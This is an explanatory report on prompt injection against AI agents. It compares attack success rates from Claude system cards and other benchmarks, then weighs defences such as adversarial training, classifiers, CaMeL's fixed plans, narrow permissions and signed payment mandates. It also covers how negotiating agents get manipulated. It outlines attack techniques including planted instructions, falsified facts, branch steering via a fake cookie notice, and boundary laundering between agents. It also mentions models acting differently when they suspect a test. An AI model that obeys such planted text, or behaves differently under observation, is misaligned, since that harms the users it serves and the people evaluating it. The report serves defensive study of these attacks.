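Anthropic publishes injection results for several surfaces in its system cards, so its models can be compared across releases. Anthropic runs these tests itself, although Gray Swan supplies some of the attacks. The table combines results from the Claude Opus 4.8 card and the Opus 5 card, released in July 2026. All results are for models with reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

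| Surface | Safeguards | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 tries per scenario | Off | 2.34% (24 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) |
| Coding | On | 0.43% (10 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 tries per scenario | Off | 0.46% (1 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use | On | 0.61% (2 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
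| Browser, 10 tries per scenario | Off | 40.0% (101 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Browser | On | 4.2% (16 of 129) | 0.5% (5 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In the browser test, safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. For an attacker with ten tries at each scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success fell from 62.8% to 3.9%.

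The result of zero successful attacks on Opus 5 depends on auto mode, a set of safeguards that screens what the agent reads and blocks dangerous actions. Without any safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 15 with reasoning switched off. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model for a result partly due to the software around it. Even the older Opus 4.8 failed in only one scenario with auto mode on. The fall from 81 scenarios to 11 with all safeguards off is the evidence that the model itself improved.

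Some customers use a configuration between these two. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, screens what the agent reads even when auto mode is off. Anthropic did not test Opus 5 in that configuration, so customers without auto mode can't use either figure as their expected failure rate. Even with auto mode, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, as noted earlier.

Progress between releases was uneven. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt to hijack Opus 4.6 during computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that 200 attempts broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.7 did far better, but Opus 4.8 lost most of that gain before Opus 5 recovered it. A company that upgraded from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 for a more capable agent also got one that was easier to hijack during computer use. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.8 was less robust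 than 4.7 in coding too, but believes that it strikes a better balance between resisting attacks and not mistaking harmless text for them.

Safeguards helped much more in the browser test than in the computer-use test. Against Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded in seven computer-use scenarios without safeguards and eight with them. The extra scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which is too small a change to suggest that the safeguards made things worse. With only 14 scenarios, the computer-use test can't distinguish Opus 5 from Opus 4.7, since attackers succeeded against each model in one scenario without safeguards.

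With safeguards off, turning on reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. This may be because the browser attacks looked more like steps in the user's task. A company can't assume that turning on reasoning will protect its agents in every setting.

### How Anthropic's near-zero rates changed with better attacks

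Anthropic had previously reported attack success rates near zero. In its coding test, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded even after 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The new version succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The difference shows how much the attacker had improved and can't be used to compare the two models.

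The browser test has a similar history. In Anthropic's 2025 test, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. By Opus 4.8, the automated attacker's success rate was close to zero. Anthropic then hired professional red teamers, and the 31.5% figure comes from their attacks in more complex web pages.

Those red teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably makes it look worse than its successors in the browser test. The coding attacker had also trained on earlier models. Anthropic presents both tests as adaptive, and the attackers knew the scenarios in advance, which few real attackers would. But for Opus 5 the browser attacks were static, because the red teamers fixed them before they could see how that model responds, and so nobody had looked for weaknesses specific to it.

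Anthropic came closest to a fully adaptive test with a one-week bug bounty for Opus 4.8. Expert red teamers competed for prizes in 12 scenarios, four each for tool calls, coding and browsing, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 was less robust in this test than Opus 4.7 but more robust than Sonnet 4.6. The equivalent bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when Anthropic released the model, so people free to attack Opus 5 directly had not yet tested the large improvement shown in the table.

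For other Claude models too, the failure rate on one surface was a poor predictor of the rate on another. With no safeguards in place, attackers broke Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in 8 of 40 coding scenarios, fewer than for Opus 5, but in 71 of 129 browser scenarios. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, failed in only 9 of the browser scenarios. These browser results reverse the pattern in the Arena, where Anthropic's more capable models failed less often.

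Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But the company also warns that, in at least some conditions, the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. In separate tests, it refused requests from malicious users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), their outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same concern applies to injection tests, because an agent that suspects a test may handle a strange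 document more carefully than it would in real use.

### How other developers' models compare

Some of the most direct comparisons between developers come from one of the competitors. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 stored attacks in 28 new scenarios, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. The figures are the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

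| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have favoured the competitors. The choice of attacks is a more serious concern. The benchmark keeps attacks that worked on several models, which makes it harder than a random selection, but it is still a static test. Anthropic says the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable with the rest because participants had attacked that model directly when the benchmark's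 attacks were collected.

The small differences near the top of the table are based on very few successful attacks. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would be about two successes, Opus 4.8's 0.5% about six, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% about 35. The gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's is therefore much better supported than the ranking among Anthropic's models. Sol is also about as vulnerable as GPT-5.5, which suggests that a new generation doesn't always help.

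The Arena's results rely less on Anthropic's own testing. Claude models were also the most robust to its live attacks, but OpenAI's GPT-5 models were well ahead of most others too. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests substantial progress by Google, though part of the drop is due to the collection including attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

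Schneier on Security concludes from the results for Opus 5 that preventing injections is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases. The system cards support the claim about specific cases, but they can't settle whether prevention is impossible in general, because a fixed set of scenarios contains only attacks that someone has already thought of.

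### False facts in place of instructions

The tests so far all use planted instructions. In July 2026, researchers described a different attack, agent data injection, which falsifies facts the agent trusts instead of giving it instructions. Suppose someone writes in a product review that the washing machine Maria wants has been withdrawn and replaced by a more expensive model, and lays out the review like the shop's stock records. If her assistant mistakes the review for a record, it may buy the more expensive machine while trying to do exactly what she asked.

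A safeguard that detects instructions would miss this review, because it contains none. Blocking dangerous actions may not help either, because buying a washing machine is the assistant's job. The attack resembles indirect injection in that a third party exploits the agent's confusion about where a text came from. It also resembles counterparty manipulation, because the false record distorts a decision the assistant is authorised to make. A low success rate for planted instructions is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist planted facts.

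### Planted instructions on the live web

The success rates in these tests estimate how often an agent obeys a planted instruction it reads. The harm also depends on how many such instructions agents encounter, which a competition can't measure. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside texts a day.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant reads 1,000 pages a day, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. The assistant would be hijacked about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years. A company running 100,000 such assistants would have about 50 hijackings a day. If attacks became ten times as common on the web, hijackings would also rise tenfold, even though the agents were no less robust.

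Researchers have shown that injections work on products in use as well as in simulations. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in 2024 and 2025 against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. In the Copilot attack, planted text led to the theft of personal information. These demonstrations are not evidence of how many criminals are attempting such attacks.

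In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint reported planted instructions on live web pages, including attempts at payment fraud. These pages are evidence of real attempts to hijack agents, but measuring how often such attempts succeed would also require records of which agents read the pages and what they did next. Victims' complaints are a poor substitute, because users may not notice an attack that leaves no trace in the agent's final answer, which was a requirement for most attacks in the Arena.

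## What protects agents, and at what cost?

A company can protect an agent by hardening the model, by designing the surrounding software so that outside text can't change the agent's plan, or by limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Each kind of protection has a drawback, usually that the agent completes fewer tasks or hands more decisions back to the user.

### Training on attacks that worked

Developers commonly harden an agent by attacking it themselves and then training it on the attacks that succeed. An automated attacker writes thousands of injections and gets a reward for each success, so it improves as it goes. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to test whether the attacker with the most successes supplies the best training material.

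Both programs attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282. The team then trained each model on each set of attacks, using two methods. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what an agent did on the same task when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

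The final test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks absent from the training, two of which could revise their text over about 250 tries. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
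| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. But only one of those differences exceeds two tasks, and for Llama the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The evidence that a larger collection can be worse for training therefore comes mainly from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The hijacking rates are high partly because the team chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

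He et al. attribute the result at least partly to repetitive attacks. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gains little by searching for another. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

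The team's own attack program earns an extra reward for new techniques. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the program condenses these descriptions into a "dictionary" of 32 basic techniques, which it rebuilds every 25 training steps. Another model then grades how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, on a scale E from 0 to 1. The extra reward is:

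coverage reward = S × (1 − E)

Here S is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A reworded version of a known trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing.

This program's collection was the largest of the three for both models, and the agents trained on it were the hardest to hijack in all four settings, with worst-case rates between 2.5% and 20%. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage in itself. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered. That is a better question than how many attacks succeeded, but the answer will depend on how the vendor decides that two attacks are distinct.

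### What the training does to ordinary work

A chatbot can protect itself from a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that refuses when it encounters an injection also abandons the user's task. Standard training seems to teach agents some of this refusal. With no attack present, Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 of 97 AgentDojo tasks before training. After imitation training on the PISmith and RL-Hammer attacks, it completed 16 and 15 respectively. With reinforcement learning instead, it completed 25 and 29.

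PIPETTE changes the training in two ways. Before each action, the agent has to write out whether the text it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves something the user asked for. The training also scores individual tokens, because a single reward for the whole task can't show the model where it went wrong. For each token the agent writes after reading an injection, the training program calculates:

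r = log [ P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) ]

A positive r means the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's, and training makes such tokens more likely. The developer can make this comparison only in training, where they know exactly which text is the injection.

With the full method, Llama completed 40 of the 97 tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 63, up from 60 before training. Two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one fewer than before. These differences are too small to suggest that the training improves ordinary work, but any harm is also small.

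The strongest adaptive attack hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of the 40 tasks before the training and 10% afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B the rate fell from 70% to 5%. These results look much better than those of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but the attacker was weaker, because it ran on a model with 4 billion parameters and was not told how PIPETTE works. The same attack hijacked a Llama model trained with MetaSecAlign in 12.5% of tasks, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against that defence in 96% of scenarios. The two tests used different tasks, and perhaps different sizes of model, but a stronger attacker would probably do better against PIPETTE too.

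### Anthropic's browser safeguards

Anthropic combined training with classifiers when it released an improved version of its browser extension in November 2025. The company trained its models on simulated web pages containing injections and rewarded them for refusing to comply. Classifiers also scan all the outside text that enters the model's input, and the software adjusts the model's behaviour when they flag an attack. Anthropic tested four models with the automated attacker described earlier:

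| Model | ASR, no safeguards | ASR, earlier safeguards | ASR, improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards barely helped, while the improved ones reduced successful attacks by at least 80% on every model. The improved safeguards also made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.5 with them was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.5 without them.

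The attacker combined techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would work against someone who had studied them. The announcement also doesn't report how often the classifiers interrupted harmless browsing, so customers can't weigh the improvement against those interruptions.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's view

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in a December 2025 post by David C that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because language models have no internal boundary between data and instructions.

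Developers have since reported much lower rates, including a rate of zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its full safeguards in the browser test. These results are strong evidence that developers can reduce the risk, but they don't refute the Centre's position, because the browser test had the limits described earlier. Anthropic itself wrote in 2025 that a 1% success rate was still a "meaningful risk".

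A model or classifier trained on examples of attacks can always encounter one unlike any of them. Parameterised queries avoid this problem in databases because they don't depend on recognising attacks. Some researchers have tried to build agents on the same principle.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it combines older techniques for tracking information inside software with Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to pay the invoice that her plumber emailed today. The process has four steps:

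1. A planning model sees Maria's request and a description of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program: find today's email from the plumber, extract the amount and account number, and pay that amount into that account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the values that the program asks for.
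3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules written in ordinary code. One rule might allow payments only to accounts that Maria has already saved.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction telling AI assistants to forward Maria's bank statements. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't send anything, and Maria's program has no step that forwards bank statements.

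The guarantee is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the injection and however many times they try, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the planning model sees only trusted text.

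CaMeL protects an agent by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both of its models are as easy to confuse as before, so the Centre's argument about language models still holds.

### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL's planning model has to write code for information it hasn't seen, so it can't read an email and then decide what to do next, as an ordinary agent would. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. It reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format because the planner couldn't see the outputs. They expect the reduction to shrink as models become better at planning, although the trend in their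 results isn't perfectly regular.

He and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-4B and five static attacks:

| Defence | ASR | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
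| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard don't seem to reduce the agent's utility when there is no attack. When an attack arrives, they discard the whole document, including the information the user needs, so an attacker who can't hijack the agent can still stop it from working. The results in the last column may differ for another model, since Nasr and colleagues found that PIGuard nearly halved the utility of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

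PIPETTE does best in every column, but its developers ran the comparison and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on having seen similar attacks, so its result is more likely to hold against a determined attacker. The 1.7% of attacks that succeeded against CaMeL needn't contradict its guarantee, because an attacker can sometimes succeed by changing a value in a step already in the plan.

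The overhead is higher for agents that operate a computer screen, because the planner has to anticipate what the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write many alternative branches, each with a check that the screen looks as expected. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The protected agents also processed 1.88 times as many tokens as unprotected ones.

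Foerster and colleagues report that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, and counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. The claimed 19% improvement for a smaller open model also depends on repeated attempts. That model completed 60 of 339 tasks without protection. With protection, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. First-attempt results matter because a user usually can't make five attempts at a task such as sending an email and keep the best result.

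Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. If Maria asks her assistant to do whatever is on the builder's checklist, the steps come from an untrusted document, and CaMeL can't follow them without losing its guarantee.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

The plumber's account number comes from the email, so a fraudster who alters the invoice can replace the number without changing the plan. CaMeL's rules on data are supposed to catch this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of a change they can block. If Maria's rule allows payments only to saved accounts, the interpreter will block the fraudster's number. It will also block the correct number the first time she hires a plumber, so she will have to check it herself.

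No rule about sources can protect her from a false amount. If the plumber charges £480 for a job worth £420, the invoice is still the proper source for the figure, and paying it follows the plan. Facts planted through agent data injection, described earlier, cause the same problem.

Someone also has to write the rules. Two studies tested CaMeL without them, one with several agents and one with computer screens, so their results measure only the fixed plan. Rules are especially hard to write for a computer screen, because "click here" might close a window or confirm a purchase, whereas "pay this account" has a clear meaning that a rule can check.

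Foerster and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack they call branch steering. Many of the planner's programs look for a cookie notice and close it, because many websites show one. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. The team tried to detect such tricks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by using a second model to check the first, but versions of the attack got past both. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also stopped the agent at many harmless pages.

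The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

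The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents that reads from an untrusted source has some request for which outside text can change the system's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes material from a tool's output.

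The test used a version of AgentDojo with several agents and 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The extra channel reduced the completion rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because the attacks were static and none of them succeeded against GPT-5.5 even with no protection. The design is stronger evidence, because it leaves planted text no route into another agent's instructions.

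### Limiting the damage

A company can limit what the agent can do in case an attacker still gets through. David C advises planning for a successful attack, which makes the choice of tools and permissions a security decision.

Permission to use a tool is often too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it leak private data in a plausible message. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in trade by AI agents, recommends permissions that apply to one narrow task and its context. Maria's assistant could receive a payment credential that works for one purchase of up to £400 and expires on Friday, instead of general access to her bank account.

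*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits by inserting the harmful tool call directly, as if someone had already taken control of the model, and checking whether the surrounding software blocks it. The test is meant to measure the software's protection rather than the model's own resistance. In a separate test of ordinary work with Claude Sonnet 4.6, enforcing the permissions reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated user who approved the actions that needed only human consent.

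A user who receives dozens of approval requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Software that tracks where data comes from can send fewer requests, because it needs approval only when an action would break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that such tracking reduced the number of requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of tasks completed. An agent that also planned its actions to avoid breaking the rules made even fewer requests.

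Confirmation works only if the user sees accurate information and can judge it. The payment software, not the agent, should display the recipient and amount, since a hijacked agent could give a misleading summary. Maria may then notice an unfamiliar account number, but she is much less likely to notice that the assistant rejected a better machine because of a false review.

Spending caps still protect users who approve without reading. Mao and colleagues point out that a loose cap allows large unauthorised payments, while a tight one blocks legitimate purchases. A cap limits the loss from each hijacking but doesn't make hijackings rarer. In the earlier illustration, a company with 100,000 assistants had about 50 hijackings a day. With a cap of £400 a day on each assistant, those hijackings could still cost about £20,000 a day. A spending cap also doesn't protect Maria's address or order history.

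### What a signed mandate can verify

New payment protocols are designed to give sellers and payment companies evidence of what a user authorised. Mao and colleagues describe one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which agents exchange "payment intents", machine-readable descriptions of proposed payments. Because the intent exists before the payment, software can compare the two. A purchase mandate adds the user's digital signature to such a description.

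Maria might sign a mandate for one washing machine, costing no more than £400 and delivered to her home. When the assistant places an order, the payment company can verify that her key signed those terms, that nobody has changed them, and that the order meets them. These checks would stop an injected instruction to buy gift cards or send the machine to another address. They could also catch some of the assistant's own mistakes. Mao and colleagues warn that an agent may reason correctly and still send the wrong payment, for example after converting units incorrectly.

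The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, protects a later stage. It lets a seller's server tie its demand for payment to the exact content of the agent's request, which makes it harder to reuse a valid payment credential with an altered request.

A signature proves only that someone used the key. If the assistant holds Maria's key, an attacker who hijacks the assistant may be able to sign a new mandate. The key should therefore stay in separate software that requires Maria's approval before signing. The signature also doesn't prove that she understood the terms or that the seller will deliver what it promised.

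There is little evidence yet on how well these protections work in practice. Mao and colleagues assessed the protocols from their specifications and public blockchain records, and treated claims about proposed features as speculative. In early 2026 they found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 and considered the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature of those they studied. Specifications only describe what a protocol should check, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate comparable to those for models and classifiers.

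Even a perfect check would approve the bad deal from the start of this report, in which Maria's assistant paid £390 for a machine worth £350 to her. The product, price and address all match her mandate. She could leave less room for manipulation by naming the exact model, the seller and a lower price, but she would have to do most of the shopping herself to choose those terms.

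## How easily are agents cheated when they buy, sell and negotiate?

A recent model seldom accepts a losing deal from an ordinary opponent. But in simple bargaining games, an opponent that has searched for the model's weaknesses can get it to accept such deals most of the time.

An agent that loses money may be incompetent, exploited or both. An incompetent agent makes bad deals with anyone, for example because it doesn't compare offers, while an exploited agent loses because the other side has found a tactic that works against it. The difference matters to deployers because a more capable model may bargain better and still be exploitable. To tell the two apart, researchers have to run the same agent against both an honest opponent and a manipulative one, and some studies include only one.

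### Losses without a cheat

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer's agent also received a budget, and the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against all nine, with 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both agents were told to get the best price, but neither was told to deceive or tuned against the other.

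As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. As sellers, the same two models accepted less than the wholesale cost in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases, and the others in 0.3% to 2.1%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900.

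No model exceeded a budget that covered the retail price. The lowest of the five budgets, however, was only 80% of the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both sides. The agents should have stopped bargaining at that budget but failed to.

Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budgets. Some paid more than the retail price, often because the seller had asked for their budget and they had disclosed it. The spending cap that protects Maria from a hijacked assistant could therefore cost her money in a negotiation. It would be safer for the payment software to enforce the £400 limit without giving the assistant the number.

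Users with weaker models got worse deals. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained with each other, the average discount was 6.1%. Replacing the seller with a weaker model raised the discount to between 11.3% and 17.4%, while replacing the buyer instead lowered it to between 3.0% and 5.1%. The worst seller received 14% less money than DeepSeek-R1 did. Its profit must have fallen by more than the 14% that Stanford HAI reports, because the wholesale cost stayed the same. For example, if an item costs $80 wholesale, selling it for $86 instead of $100 cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

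Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar disadvantage when agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them with no further human input. The market ran four times in parallel, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone and twice with each person having an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer (13% and 12% of the mean price). Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

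The employees didn't seem to notice the gap. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. But people exchanged real goods only for the deals from one all-Opus run, so the Haiku deals they judged were never carried out. They might judge a deal more carefully if it had cost them money.

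Stronger models can also fail to shop around. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor. An agent searches, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain from a transaction is:

utility = V × F − P

V is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price.

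When agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could choose among the three best matches, customers' total gain came close to the maximum possible. In a separate test with ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced that gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Even at its least biased, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. A business could exploit this by replying faster than its competitors, without making any false claims.

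### Persuasion and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues then tested five kinds of manipulation that a dishonest business might put in its description. Three were ordinary sales tricks: invented awards, invented popularity and frightening claims about competitors. The other two were planted instructions to choose the business, one disguised as an emergency alert.

The planted instructions often sent every payment to the manipulator when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. Invented awards and popularity also increased the payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. All five manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, manipulators usually averaged less than 1.0 payment out of a possible 3.0, although the emergency alert raised this to 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market.

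Qwen3-14B also paid manipulators very little, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone. Its low payments are therefore not evidence of robustness, and the same applies to an assistant that avoids being cheated because it gives up before checkout.

These figures measure payments to the manipulator, not customers' losses. A restaurant with invented awards may still serve the right meal at a fair price. The manipulations were also static, so Sonnet 4.5's result is good evidence that it resists these five tricks but weak evidence that it would resist a business that keeps trying new ones.

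### Absurd stories about coffee beans

Several of the same researchers later looked for tricks that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) describes a smaller market with one seller and one buyer. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4, while the buyer has $30 and values each at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefits both sides. They have five turns to agree, and either can walk away.

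To find unusual tricks, the team had a language model draw about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. The articles covered subjects far from trade, such as neural networks and Australian history, and many of the strategies were absurd. In one, the buyer cites an invented treaty that limits the price of coffee. In another, the buyer claims that its payment software is mathematically unable to offer more.

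GPT-5 played the buyer and used these strategies against three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

When GPT-5 bargained with itself 1,000 times without the strategies, neither side ever took a loss. By the 3/n rule, its ordinary loss rate is probably below 0.3%, so the strategies seem to have caused at least some of the losses. Huang and colleagues give no such baseline for Qwen3-4B. Part of its 17.1% could be plain incompetence, since the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B often sold below cost to ordinary buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

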